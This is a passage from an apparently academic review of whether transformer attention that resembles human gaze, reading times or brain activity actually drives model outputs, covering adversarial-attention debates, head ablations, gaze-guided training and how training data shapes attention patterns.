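The objects that scored highest also held people's gaze about as long as those DeepGaze IIE selected, both for 45 people describing 36 pictures and for 6,720 people freely viewing 40 others. The 36 pictures formed pairs that look alike but show different events. Human gaze maps for the two pictures in a pair had a median correlation of only 0.25, so people looked in different places when the meaning changed. DeepGaze's maps hardly changed (0.95), and the maps from descriptions fell in between (0.50 and 0.55 for the two versions of the method).

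The method can underestimate or overestimate an object's importance. If an image shows a birthday party with a cake, candles and party hats, removing only the cake still leaves a birthday party, so each object may get a low score although together they define the scene. Removing a table can leave plates hanging in the air, and if the new description mentions floating plates, the table gets too high a score.

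## Whether human-like attention does the model's work

People who infer meaning from a human-like attention map rely on an argument with three premises:

1. A head attends to the same words or image regions as people do.
2. It attends to them because their content matters to the task.
3. The model's output depends on this attention.

An attention map shows what meaning a model uses if a head attends to the words people would mark, does so because of what those words mean, and contributes to the model's answer. Suppose a model is asked whether the mushrooms in "The mushrooms by the gate are not poisonous" are safe to eat. One head puts most of its weight on "not", which most people would also mark. That head might attend to any short word in the same place, whether or not it expresses negation. Or it might respond to negation while the model gets its answer from a different head.

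Comparisons with gaze and reading times test only the first premise, and they give it moderate support. To test whether content matters, researchers have to change the content but keep its position, as Kamath and colleagues did when they replaced "yellow" features with "red" ones. Testing whether the output depends on attention requires changing the attention itself. Kewenig and colleagues did this in CLIP, but they changed all layers at once, which probably damaged the model too much for the result to be informative.

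### Different attention, same answer

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if a heatmap explains a prediction, a very different heatmap should produce a different prediction. They trained models to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most used a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions. A single attention layer then averaged the LSTM's vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction.

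They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient for that word and the change in the output when they left the word out. They scored agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A $\tau$ of 0.4 means the measures agree on 70% of pairs. Across the datasets, attention's average agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 with leaving words out. The two other measures generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

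Agreement with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 when Jain and Wallace used an encoder that processes each word separately. They suspect the LSTM causes the mismatch, because it mixes information from the whole text into every word's vector before the model applies attention. An invented example with the words "the dull plot" illustrates the effect of this mixing. Each word's vector has a score for how positive the review is. The model averages the scores using the attention weights and converts the result $s$ to a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

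| Encoder | Score of "the" | Score of "dull" | Score of "plot" | Output with 80% of weight on "dull" | Output with 80% of weight on "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word separately | 0.2 | −4.0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Both directions | −1.9 | −2.2 | −2.0 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

In the first row, moving the weight to "the" almost eliminates the negative prediction. In the second, the LSTM has already spread the effect of "dull" to the neighbouring words, so moving the weight has little effect.

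Jain and Wallace then changed the weights of their trained models. Randomly shuffling the attention weights often barely changed the output, even when one word had received most of the attention. They also searched for adversarial attention, meaning weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the original and adversarial weights was close to its maximum (0.69 with natural logarithms). In one negative film review, the original attention highlighted "waste" and the adversarial attention highlighted "was". With either set of weights, the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive.

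The exception was a task in which a model judged from hospital discharge summaries whether patients had diabetes. When it judged that a patient did, shuffling the attention weights changed the output a lot, and the search found no very different weights that preserved the output. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in such summaries are strong evidence of diabetes. The output depended much less on particular weights when the model judged that a patient did not have diabetes, so this dependence varies with the answer as well as the task.

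### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparisons with other importance measures but objected to the adversarial experiment. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, without changing the part of the model that computes them, and nobody had shown that a trained model would produce such weights. The film reviews averaged 179 words and the output was one number, so, unsurprisingly, many sets of weights gave the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

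They proposed four tests for classifiers:

- **Equal weights.** Train the model with attention fixed at the same value for every word. If it does just as well, the task doesn't need attention.
- **Random seeds.** Train eight models that differ only in their random starting values, to find out how much attention varies anyway.
- **Guided model.** Give the weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately, and check whether they help it.
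- **Trained adversary.** Train a whole new model to make the same predictions as the original with different attention.

The adversary minimises

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\Vert\,\alpha_b)$$

The first term is the difference between the two models' predicted probabilities. The second measures how far the adversary's attention $\alpha_a$ is from the original attention $\alpha_b$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards that distance.

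Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped two news-topic tasks because equal attention weights lowered the score on them by less than 0.01. The table shows F1 scores for the other four tasks. F1 measures classification accuracy, and a perfect score is 1. The adversaries in the table were trained with $\lambda=0.001$.

| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
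|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| LSTM, adversarial | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Guided model, learned by LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Guided model, equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Guided model, adversarial | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversaries' attention diverged from the original by 0.58 to 0.65, close to the maximum, yet only the diabetes model lost much accuracy. A milder diabetes adversary kept the original score of 0.775 with a divergence of 0.41. So a trained model can consistently produce different attention from the original and still make the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede this, although they found that attention is much harder to change than the text-by-text search suggested.

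Variation across random seeds also makes some of the earlier results less impressive. For patients without diabetes, attention varied a lot between ordinary models trained with different seeds, so a very different adversarial attention map means little. But for film-review sentences, attention was stable across seeds.

Wiegreffe and Pinter emphasize the guided model most. The LSTM's learned weights helped the guided model in all four tasks, while the adversarial weights did worse than equal weights on both kinds of film review. They conclude that trained attention learns something meaningful about the words. This is good evidence for the second premise, since the weights evidently pick out words that are informative on their own. But it doesn't establish the third, because the adversarial LSTM classified full reviews as well as the original did, using weights that were useless to the guided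 model. Its vectors presumably carried the information from other words.

### What the exchange settled

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that an LSTM classifier can reach the same prediction with very different attention, so a heatmap can't be the only faithful explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that a heatmap can still be a plausible explanation, and that researchers can test how useful it is for a given dataset.

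It remains unclear how common the problem is. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train adversaries for question answering and sentence inference, but the method failed to produce different attention. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that the training makes adversaries harder to find, because an adversary that has to repeat even the original model's mistakes will probably rely on the same patterns in the data and so attend to similar words. It also points out that a very different attention map may show another good reason for the same prediction. For example, if a review calls a film "dull" and "lifeless", either word justifies a negative verdict.

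These results don't transfer directly to transformers, because the classifiers had one attention layer with one set of weights. A transformer mixes information between positions in every layer, so we might expect even more ways to reach the same output. But attention controls this mixing, so changing a head in an early layer could affect everything after it. The exchange also did not involve human gaze or brain recordings. To find out whether human-like attention matters, researchers need to select heads by their similarity to such recordings and remove them.

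### Removing brain-like heads

Pinier and colleagues did this in 17 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to complete abstract patterns. For instance, "cup cup cup pen cup cup cup" has the pattern AAABAAA, and the next word should be "pen". There were eight patterns, and each prompt included three solved examples. People had done the same task with icons while researchers tracked their eyes and recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG).

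The researchers gave every head three scores:

- **Brain score.** They took the EEG signal from the front of the scalp in the 600 milliseconds after each fixation began. They then used representational similarity analysis to compare how this signal and the attention head's output differed between patterns.
- **Function-vector score.** They corrupted the prompts so that the pattern was no longer recognisable, then inserted the head's average output from intact prompts. If this raised the probability of "pen" from 0.10 to 0.14, the head's effect would be 0.04. Heads with the largest average effects are function-vector heads.
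- **Concept-vector score.** They measured whether the head's outputs were similar whenever the pattern was the same, regardless of whether the items were English words, German words or symbols, and whether the question was open or multiple choice. The highest-scoring heads are concept-vector heads.

A head can represent a pattern without helping the model complete it, which is why the last two scores can differ. Pinier and colleagues cite earlier work on verbal analogies in which concept-vector heads generalised across languages and formats. The heads that supported the answers represented the analogies less consistently. (Concept-vector heads are a separate category from the concept induction heads that copy a word's meaning.)

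Within each model, brain scores hardly correlated with function-vector scores. The rank correlations averaged 0.017 and ranged from −0.017 to 0.077. The correlation between brain and concept-vector scores averaged 0.10 but varied more, from −0.20 to 0.33. This correlation was positive in all the Llama models and negative in the instruction-tuned Qwen models.

A rank correlation over all heads is a weak test, though, because most heads probably have almost no effect and their order is largely noise. To save time, the researchers used gradients to estimate the effects of inserting outputs in most models. In Llama-3.1-70B, the top heads were nearly the same with these estimates as with the full procedure, but the two rankings of all heads correlated at only 0.60.

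Removing heads gives a clearer answer. The researchers ranked heads by each score, set their outputs to zero starting with the highest, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random heads. The table shows the largest extra drop in accuracy relative to random removal on the average curve. The last two rows cover heads grouped by where they attend.

| Heads removed first | Largest loss beyond random (percentage points) | Share of heads removed at that point |
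|---|---|---|
| Function-vector | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Concept-vector | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Brain-like | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Attending to repeated items | 11.2 | 15.5% |
| Attending to the odd one out | at most 0.3 | |

Brain-like heads contribute, since removing them lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did in 15 of the 17 models. But the drop was less than a third of the drop from removing function-vector heads, even though almost twice as many brain-like heads were removed. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 125 function-vector heads, or 2.4% of the total, reduced accuracy from 71.5% to below 25%, the chance level for a choice among four options.

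### Heads that attend to the odd one out

Pinier and colleagues found two recurring attention patterns among the brain-like heads. Repetition heads attend mainly to repeated items, such as the second "cup". Novelty heads attend to the item that appears only once, such as "pen". The researchers defined both patterns in Llama-3.1-70B and then looked for heads with similar patterns in the other models.

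People also looked at the odd one out. After subtracting the average preference for each position in the sequence, attention in the strongest novelty heads correlated with human gaze at 0.37 on average, and the correlation was positive in all 17 models. For repetition heads, the average correlation was −0.29, and it was negative in every model. Yet over most of the tested range, removing novelty heads reduced accuracy less than removing random heads. With 30% of heads removed, accuracy was about 14 percentage points higher when the removed heads were novelty heads than when they were random ones.

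This is a direct counterexample to the argument from human-like maps. The model can still do the task without most of these heads, even though they attend to the same item as people do and that item is often the answer. A heatmap would make them look like the heads that solve the task.

The experiment provides less evidence about why the heads attend there. In five of the eight patterns, the odd one out is also the correct answer, and novelty heads matched gaze much better on those five (0.47) than on the other three (0.12). So people and models could be responding to the answer or just to a rare item. Function-vector heads also agreed with gaze on the five patterns (0.28) but not on the other three (0.00). Heads that differ greatly in importance can therefore attend to the same place.

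Novelty heads were also common throughout the models, not just among the brain-like heads. On average, 47% of all heads matched the pattern, compared with 44% of the 20 most brain-like heads in each model. Pinier and colleagues suggest that the pattern may be a by-product of training. Softmax makes even an unimportant head put its weight somewhere, but this doesn't explain why so many heads put it on the odd one out.

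A further experiment in Llama-3.1-70B complicates the claim that novelty heads are dispensable. Removing 130 repetition heads lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, while removing 130 novelty heads from roughly the same layers, as a control, lowered it by 15 points. The random sets in the main experiment were not matched by layer, so removing heads in order of novelty may have looked harmless partly because the first heads removed were in layers where removals matter less. The 130-head experiment did not include a random set of the same size from the same layers, so we can't tell whether these novelty heads mattered more than other heads in those layers.

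Removing the repetition heads also didn't erase the pattern from the model. A classifier trained on the outputs of later concept-vector heads still identified the pattern in every trial. Novelty heads also mattered little on eight other tasks, including retrieving a fact and working out what a pronoun refers to. Removing them did less harm than removing random heads on seven of these tasks and about as much on the eighth. The researchers ran these eight tasks only in Llama-3.1-70B.

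The study's human data are limited. The brain score compares 28 pairs of patterns with one group-average signal from one part of the scalp, and people who contributed more data count for more in that average. Heads chosen using another kind of brain signal might matter more. Similarity to this EEG signal also differs from similarity to gaze, so the result for brain-like heads may not hold for every head that matches human gaze. The smallest Qwen models scored only 25% and 29.5% before any heads were removed, so they had little accuracy to lose.

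### Evidence that brain-like parts matter

Two other studies found that brain-like parts or properties of models are important for language. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) adapted a method that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, then selected the units that responded most selectively to sentences. A unit here is one entry in the vector that a whole transformer layer produces, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072 units.

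In ten models, removing the most selective 0.125% of units clearly damaged performance on three language benchmarks, while removing random units had little effect. With the most selective 1% removed, models that had completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog" produced nonsense such as "foolfoolfool". The selected units also predicted activity in people's language areas better than random units did, at least when the researchers used a small number of units.

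This doesn't contradict the results of Pinier and colleagues. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units for their response to language, not their similarity to the brain, and then found that these units were more brain-like. Their random control may also be too weak. Units that respond strongly to sentences might be more active in general, and removing a very active unit would change the model more, whatever its function. Equally active units without a preference for sentences would be a better control.

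In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) altered the match between language models' representations and human brain responses. They used fMRI recordings of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or transcripts of spoken stories, and further trained BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model on the same texts. They trained one version of each model to remove any information that could predict the brain responses while still learning to predict words. A control version had the same training, but with the brain images shuffled so that they no longer matched the text.

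They compared the versions on more than 200 tests of what the models' vectors contain, such as grammar, word meaning and reasoning. The version with less brain-like vectors did worse than the control more often than it did better. This difference was significant overall, and the control accounts for any harm from the unusual training. The effect was less consistent in GPT-2, where it just missed significance with the *Harry Potter* data (p = 0.055) and the results with the spoken stories were mixed because training had removed less of the resemblance to brain activity.

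However, brain responses to a story depend on its words and grammar, so a model that loses everything that predicts those responses will probably lose some knowledge of language too. Keeping word prediction intact on one chapter doesn't rule this out. The study therefore gives good evidence that brain-predictive information is useful, but the resemblance to the brain may result from that usefulness rather than cause it. The study also examines the content of the models' vectors, not whether their attention has to look human.

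### Attention in models of cells

Biologists make a similar argument about transformers that process the activity of genes in a cell, with each gene as a token. If one gene attends strongly to another, researchers may infer that one regulates the other. They compare the attention weights with databases of known biological relations instead of with human gaze, and they can check the inference independently by suppressing a gene in an experiment.

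*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this in two such models, scGPT and Geneformer. Their attention reflected biology, with protein interactions in early layers and gene regulation in later ones. The test was whether attention could also predict which other genes change when an experimenter suppresses one.

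In data from one human cell line, Geneformer's attention scored an AUC of 0.704. A simple correlation between the genes' activity scored 0.703, and the variance of each gene's activity scored 0.881 without any information about pairs of genes. A predictor that combined simple statistics for single genes reached 0.895, and adding attention lowered this by 0.0004. In a second cell line, attention clearly beat correlation (0.748 against 0.658) but was worse than variance (0.866). *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) similarly found that the models' internal vectors encode which genes belong to the same pathways or tend to be active together, but little about which genes control which.

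Kendiukhov also ranked all 324 of Geneformer's heads by how well they matched known regulatory relations. Removing the top 50 lowered the AUC from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not significant, while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. The heads that best match known regulatory relations therefore seem less important than random ones.

But the design of this test may explain the result. The starting score of 0.704 is the same as the score of the attention in layer 13. If the test measured that attention throughout, changes to later layers could not have affected the score. Removing all the heads in layer 14 did leave it at exactly 0.704. Because the biological signal was concentrated in late layers, the random heads would have included more early ones, which feed into layer 13. The comparison with simple statistics is therefore much stronger evidence than the removal of heads.

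### Training models on human attention

If human-like attention helps a model, training a model to attend as people do should improve it. Jain and Wallace suggested tying attention to the rationales people mark. *Gaze Attention* (Song, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways researchers have used human gaze in vision-language models. Voila-A takes a record of where the user is looking as an additional input. Gaze-VLM uses gaze only in training, to push the model's attention towards human gaze maps.

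Extra input can help a model for a reason unrelated to human-like attention. Suppose a photograph shows two cups, and the user looks at the left one and asks, "What is written on this?" The model can use the gaze to identify which cup the user means, but it could also use an arrow pointing to that cup.

The approach used in Gaze-VLM is a better test, because the finished model doesn't receive anyone's gaze. In its simplest form, such training minimises

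$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,D(g,a)$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the error on the task, $g$ is the human gaze map, $a$ is the model's attention map, $D$ is the distance between them and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. If people look at the left cup in 80% of their fixations and the model gives it 30% of its attention, the penalty pushes the model to raise that share.

A better score after such training could still have several causes. The penalty makes attention more concentrated, which might help even if it concentrates on the wrong things. It could also teach the model to favour the centre of the picture. A good experiment would train comparison models on gaze maps from other pictures, on the centre prior, and on equally concentrated maps made without human data. The first comparison corresponds to the shuffled brain images that Merlin and Toneva used. Only an advantage over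 all three would show that the improvement came from where people looked in each picture.

The comparison with concentrated attention matters because Song and colleagues' model learns to attend selectively without any gaze data. It divides the image tokens into small regions and averages the keys in each region. For each new word, every head compares its query with these averages, selects the regions that match best and attends only to their tokens. A region that a head skips for one word is still available for the next. A few additional learned tokens summarise the whole image.

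They trained this model and an ordinary one with the same architecture on the same amount of data. The table shows each model's average score on image benchmarks.

| Image tokens available per word | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 576 | 59.7 |
| 288, plus 4 summary tokens | 61.1 |
| 144, plus 4 summary tokens | 61.2 |
| 72, plus 4 summary tokens | 60.4 |

In one example, the model's attention moved from the flowers to the cat to the grass as it described each. It learned this only by predicting the next word. The improvement is small, and this comparison doesn't separate the effect of selecting regions from that of the summary tokens. But the result does mean a model trained on gaze should do better than one with equally selective attention, not just one that can attend to everything.

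Merlin and Toneva provide a partly controlled test with brain data. They trained another version of each language model to predict the fMRI images better. This version did better on the language tests than the control with shuffled images in every setting, and better than the original model in most settings, but not all. However, they trained the control to remove information that predicts the shuffled images, and the new version to predict the real ones. The two versions therefore differ in their training goal as well as in the brain data. A fairer control would be a model trained to predict shuffled images.

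When training penalizes a head for differing from human attention, its human-like map is no longer evidence that the same content is useful to the model. The head could even match human gaze while its value vectors shrink towards zero, so that it contributes almost nothing to the output. To rule this out, researchers would have to remove the trained heads and check whether the improvement from this training disappears.

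## How training data changes the correspondence

Developers can penalize a model during training when its attention differs from human gaze, but most language models and VLMs learn without this penalty. Any agreement between their attention and human gaze must come from their design, their ordinary training, or both.

Training data can change in four ways. Suppose a model learns from a billion words of English news. Giving it ten billion words changes the amount of data. Replacing the news with Greek or computer code changes the content. Repeating the same phrases more often changes the statistics. Adding captioned photographs changes the kind of data.

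These changes are hard to make separately. Captions add text as well as images, and a larger corpus usually means more training steps. Researchers also have to hold the model's design fixed, because design alone can make a large difference. The four captioning models that Christian and colleagues trained on identical data reached between 47% and 89% of the human reference.

### Amount of text

The cleanest experiment on the amount of training data measured attention sinks, not agreement with people. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* trained small models of the LLaMA 2 design on corpora of between 50 million and 5 billion tokens. Every model trained for 20,000 steps of about a million tokens each, or about 20 billion tokens in total, so training repeated the largest corpus about 4 times and the smallest about 400 times. The paper counted a head as a sink if it gave the first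 token an average weight above 0.3.

In the model trained on 5 billion tokens, 18% of heads became sinks, compared with fewer than 1% in the models trained on 50 or 100 million. The models with little data also overfitted, meaning they memorized their training text and got worse at predicting new text. The researchers argue that the small amount of data, not the overfitting, prevented the sinks. But these models began to overfit between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when sinks appeared in the 5-billion-token model. They never trained normally beyond the point where we would expect sinks, so it is hard to rule out overfitting as the cause.

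The number of different tokens mattered more than the number processed. When the researchers varied the batch from 0.25 to 2 million tokens per step, the share of sink heads stayed between 16% and 18%. Training settings unrelated to data had larger effects. Raising weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share of sink heads from 18% to 41%. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter and training for four times as long reduced the share to 6%, although that model predicted text slightly better.

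Attention sinks affect scores such as Jensen-Shannon divergence, so two models can differ in raw agreement with people because one was trained on more text, or merely because they were trained with different weight decay.

### The sudden appearance of grammatical attention

Researchers can also keep the corpus fixed and track how attention changes during training. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT models on Wikipedia and books from three random starting points. They used Clark and colleagues' method to score how well the attention heads matched annotated grammar. This match rose abruptly during a steep drop in the training loss, between 20,000 and 30,000 steps, and then levelled off. Each step used 256 passages of 512 tokens, so the rise came after roughly 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens.

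They located such jumps by finding the step $t$ at which a score $f$ speeds up most:

$$\text{break}=\arg\max_t\;\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

Suppose a score is 0.10 at 15,000 steps, 0.12 at 20,000 and 0.40 at 25,000. It gains 0.02 before step 20,000 and 0.28 after it, a difference of 0.26. If no other step has a larger difference, the break is at step 20,000.

Soon after the jump in attention, the models' grammatical ability also jumped. They began to do well on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence ("the roses grow") than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one ("the roses grows"). This order fits the idea that the heads make the ability possible, but doesn't prove it.

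Chen and colleagues therefore changed the attention during training by adding a term to the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{words}}+\lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in D(i)}\gamma(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $L_{\text{words}}$ is the usual error in filling in masked words, $D(i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between word $i$ and one of those words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between grammatically linked words, and a negative one rewards it. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, and the researchers trained each model further on these tasks before testing it.

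| Attention between linked words | Loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Penalising attention between grammatically linked words throughout training lowered the BLiMP score by seven points, which suggests that BERT normally needs this attention to learn grammar. This result complements the pruning results of Voita and colleagues because it concerns learning and not just the finished model. However, many grammatically linked words are neighbours, so the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues compare the early effect to treating a passage as an unordered bag of words. Penalising attention between equally close words that have no grammatical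 link would show how much of the damage comes from losing the grammatical links.

The row for rewarded attention suggests that training models to attend as people do may make them worse. Rewarding attention that follows linguists' annotations helped early in training, but by 100,000 steps the model was much worse at predicting words and at GLUE, and no better at grammar. Among ordinary models with different random starting points, a closer match with grammar didn't go with greater ability either. Penalizing such attention briefly at the start gave a small advantage that was no longer significant after longer training, while a prolonged penalty prevented the jump.

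The experiment shows when grammatical attention appears and that later abilities depend on it. Because all these models learned from the same corpus, it doesn't show which texts produce that attention.

### Human reading times during training

More training doesn't always make a model's predictions more like a reader's. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, followed how well surprisal predicted reading times as models trained. They measured the benefit of surprisal by fitting two regressions and comparing their log-likelihoods, which are higher when a regression makes the observed reading times more probable:

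$$\Delta LL = LL_{\text{baseline and surprisal}}-LL_{\text{baseline}}$$

The benefit rose to a peak early in training and then levelled off or fell, even though the models kept getting better at predicting text. Oh and Schuler had placed this peak at about two billion tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox suspected that the number was a coincidence and that the peak comes when specialised heads form, namely induction heads and heads that follow grammar. They trained GPT-2 models with different batch sizes, which moves the point at which such heads form, and the peak moved too. Across models whose peaks differed by three orders of magnitude in tokens, the peak coincided closely with the formation of these heads in three of four collections of reading data, all except MECO.

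It is less clear whether the heads cause the decline. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, removing the heads with the strongest induction behaviour tended to improve the fit to one set of reading times. In small GPT-2 models, the relation was often reversed. Suppressing specialised heads during training reduced the decline. But induction heads can't be the whole explanation, because a model with a single attention layer also declined, and induction heads need two layers working together.

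These surprisal results don't show whether the attention weights also become less human-like. The trends for surprisal and attention went in opposite directions for model size, so we shouldn't assume they agree for training data.

### Repetition and other statistics

Researchers know most about how data shapes attention for induction heads, because they can control how often a text repeats itself. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on English web text. To detect induction heads, they gave the models a random sequence twice in a row and measured how much weight each head put on the token that had followed the current token the first time.

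With natural text, they could predict when the heads would form from just two training settings. If $B$ is the number of passages in a batch and $C$ the number of tokens in a passage, the number of updates needed is about

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

With batches of 16 passages of 1,024 tokens each, induction heads should form after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 128 passages of the same length, they should form after about 1,300 updates, or 170 million tokens. Larger batches therefore produce induction heads after fewer updates but more text, so the amount of data needed varies even for one corpus. Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986 in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and including model size did not significantly improve the prediction.

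Aoyama and colleagues then kept the batch and passage size fixed and changed only the share of passages in which a pair of adjacent tokens occurs more than once. More repetition made induction heads grow faster and end up stronger, but didn't significantly change when they appeared. When only 30% of passages had repeated pairs, no induction heads formed. The experiment changed the statistics of the text while holding the amount constant, although choosing passages by their repetition may also have changed their subject matter.

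To control repetition more precisely, the researchers generated artificial text using the word-to-word frequencies of real text. They set the frequency of repetition, which is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token, and its reliability, which is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before.

| Text | Repeated tokens | Followed by the same token as before | Frequency | Reliability |
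|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 900 | 90 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Both texts contain 90 complete repetitions. Yet in the experiment, models trained on text like A formed induction heads and models trained on text like B did not. Copying what came next last time is a good strategy in A and a bad one in B. From 60 models, Aoyama and colleagues estimated the boundary as

$$\text{reliability}=0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

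This formula puts the boundary at a reliability of about 0.37 when the frequency is 0.1 and about 0.16 when the frequency is 0.9. It is approximate, since in the actual runs a reliability of 0.3 was enough at a frequency of 0.1.

In a last set of experiments, the researchers also made up the word-to-word probabilities. By their main measure, no induction heads formed when each word was independent of the one before it, no matter how much repetition they added. Near the boundary between text that produced heads and text that didn't, two other properties helped: the skewed distribution of natural language, in which a few words are very common and most are rare, and categories, which here are groups of words that tend to be followed by similar words. When repetition had a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only in text with both properties. The categories are the nearest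 thing to meaning in these experiments, but heads formed without them when repetition was abundant and reliable.

If two models differ in how strongly they attend from "Aunt" back to "Sally", this may therefore be because one was trained on more repetitive text. Aoyama and colleagues did not compare attention with any human measure, so we don't know whether more repetition would make a model more or less like human readers.

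A bright cell in a heatmap can also reflect how developers prepared the training text, including which tokens they put in particular positions. In the experiments on attention sinks, putting a random token at the start of every training passage increased the share of first-token sinks from 18% to 27%. With random tokens in the first two positions, the sink mostly moved to the second. When the researchers put the same fixed token in the second or third position of every passage, nearly 70% of heads used that position as a sink.

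### Subject matter and language

None of the experiments on sinks, grammar and induction heads replaces one subject or language in the training data with another and then compares the resulting attention with people's. The share of sink heads barely changed across 17 kinds of text, but the text was varied at test time, not in training. Brandl and Hollenstein's comparison of 13 languages used the same multilingual models throughout, so it doesn't show what would happen if a model had learned from a different language.

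Comparing code models with programmers would raise a similar problem if researchers set the result beside a score for ordinary reading. The training corpus would differ, but so would the text, the readers and their task. Programmers may look back at a variable's definition in a way that newspaper readers never need to. To isolate the effect of learning from code, researchers would have to run a code model and an otherwise identical prose model on the same programs and compare both with the same programmers' gaze.

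Christian and colleagues come closer to changing only the content, though this was not the purpose of their experiment. The transformer decoders' attention changed markedly after they added captions for the social task that numbered less than 1% of the original captions, so a small amount of data with a new focus can apparently redirect attention substantially.

Even here, the two versions of each model differ in more than the content of their training captions. The second version had more training, and no comparison model received the same amount of extra training on ordinary captions. The maps also average attention over the words of the caption, so they may differ partly because the models wrote about different things. Finally, the published scores compare each version only with the gaze of people doing the corresponding task, so they don't show whether training on social captions brought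 attention closer to the gaze of people doing the social task.

### Learning with and without labels

Two models can be trained on the same photographs but for different tasks. In supervised training, people provide the answers, such as the label "dog", and the model learns to reproduce them. In self-supervised training, the task comes from the images themselves. For instance, a model might learn to produce similar vectors for two crops of one photograph.

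The training method seems to affect how closely attention agrees with human gaze. According to Christian and colleagues' summary of earlier work, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) found that attention in vision transformers resembled human gaze after self-supervised training but not after supervised training. Both used the same architecture, so architecture can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that a classifier needs only enough evidence to choose a label. A patch of fur may be enough for "dog", while self-supervised training that matches two crops of an image may require the model to represent the whole animal. This is a guess, and a vision transformer's agreement with gaze could also come from following outlines or the centre of the picture.

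Christian and colleagues also cite Fel and colleagues (2022), who found that as image models became more accurate, the features they relied on became less like those people attend to. Fel and colleagues did not study attention weights, but their result is another reason to doubt that getting better at a labelled task makes a model rely on the same features as people.

Differences in training objective complicate any comparison between text-only models and VLMs. A model that learns to describe photographs receives new data and a new task at the same time, so either could explain better agreement with people.

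### Text-only models and their vision-language versions

Developers often make a VLM by taking a finished language model and training it further with images. The two models then share a design and most of their training, so they are much easier to compare than models like FLAVA and GPT-4. Wu and colleagues used three such pairs, each with about seven billion parameters in the language model. They gave both models in each pair the same sentences and no images, to test whether training on images changes how a model processes text. Kewenig and colleagues instead tested the effect of images shown alongside the text.

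| | Qwen2 and Qwen2-VL | DeepSeek-LLM and DeepSeek-VL | Mistral and Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the language model | all weights | all weights | small additions only |
| Further training | about 1.4 trillion text and image tokens | about 400 billion vision-language tokens | about 1.5 billion images and 225 billion text tokens |
| Similarity of hidden vectors (RSA) | 0.897 | 0.810 | 0.952 |
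| Divergence of attention, first word removed | 0.0189 | 0.0197 | 0.0064 |

Idefics2 changed least because its developers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original matrices unchanged and learns a small correction to each. For comparison, the unrelated models Qwen2 and Mistral had an RSA similarity of 0.574. None of the models were instruction-tuned, so instruction tuning can't explain the differences within pairs.

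The human data came from the same 52 native English readers as in Gao and colleagues' studies. After excluding incomplete recordings, Wu and colleagues analysed the eye movements of 51 readers and the fMRI responses of 50. They predicted both from attention weights with the held-out ridge regression described earlier.

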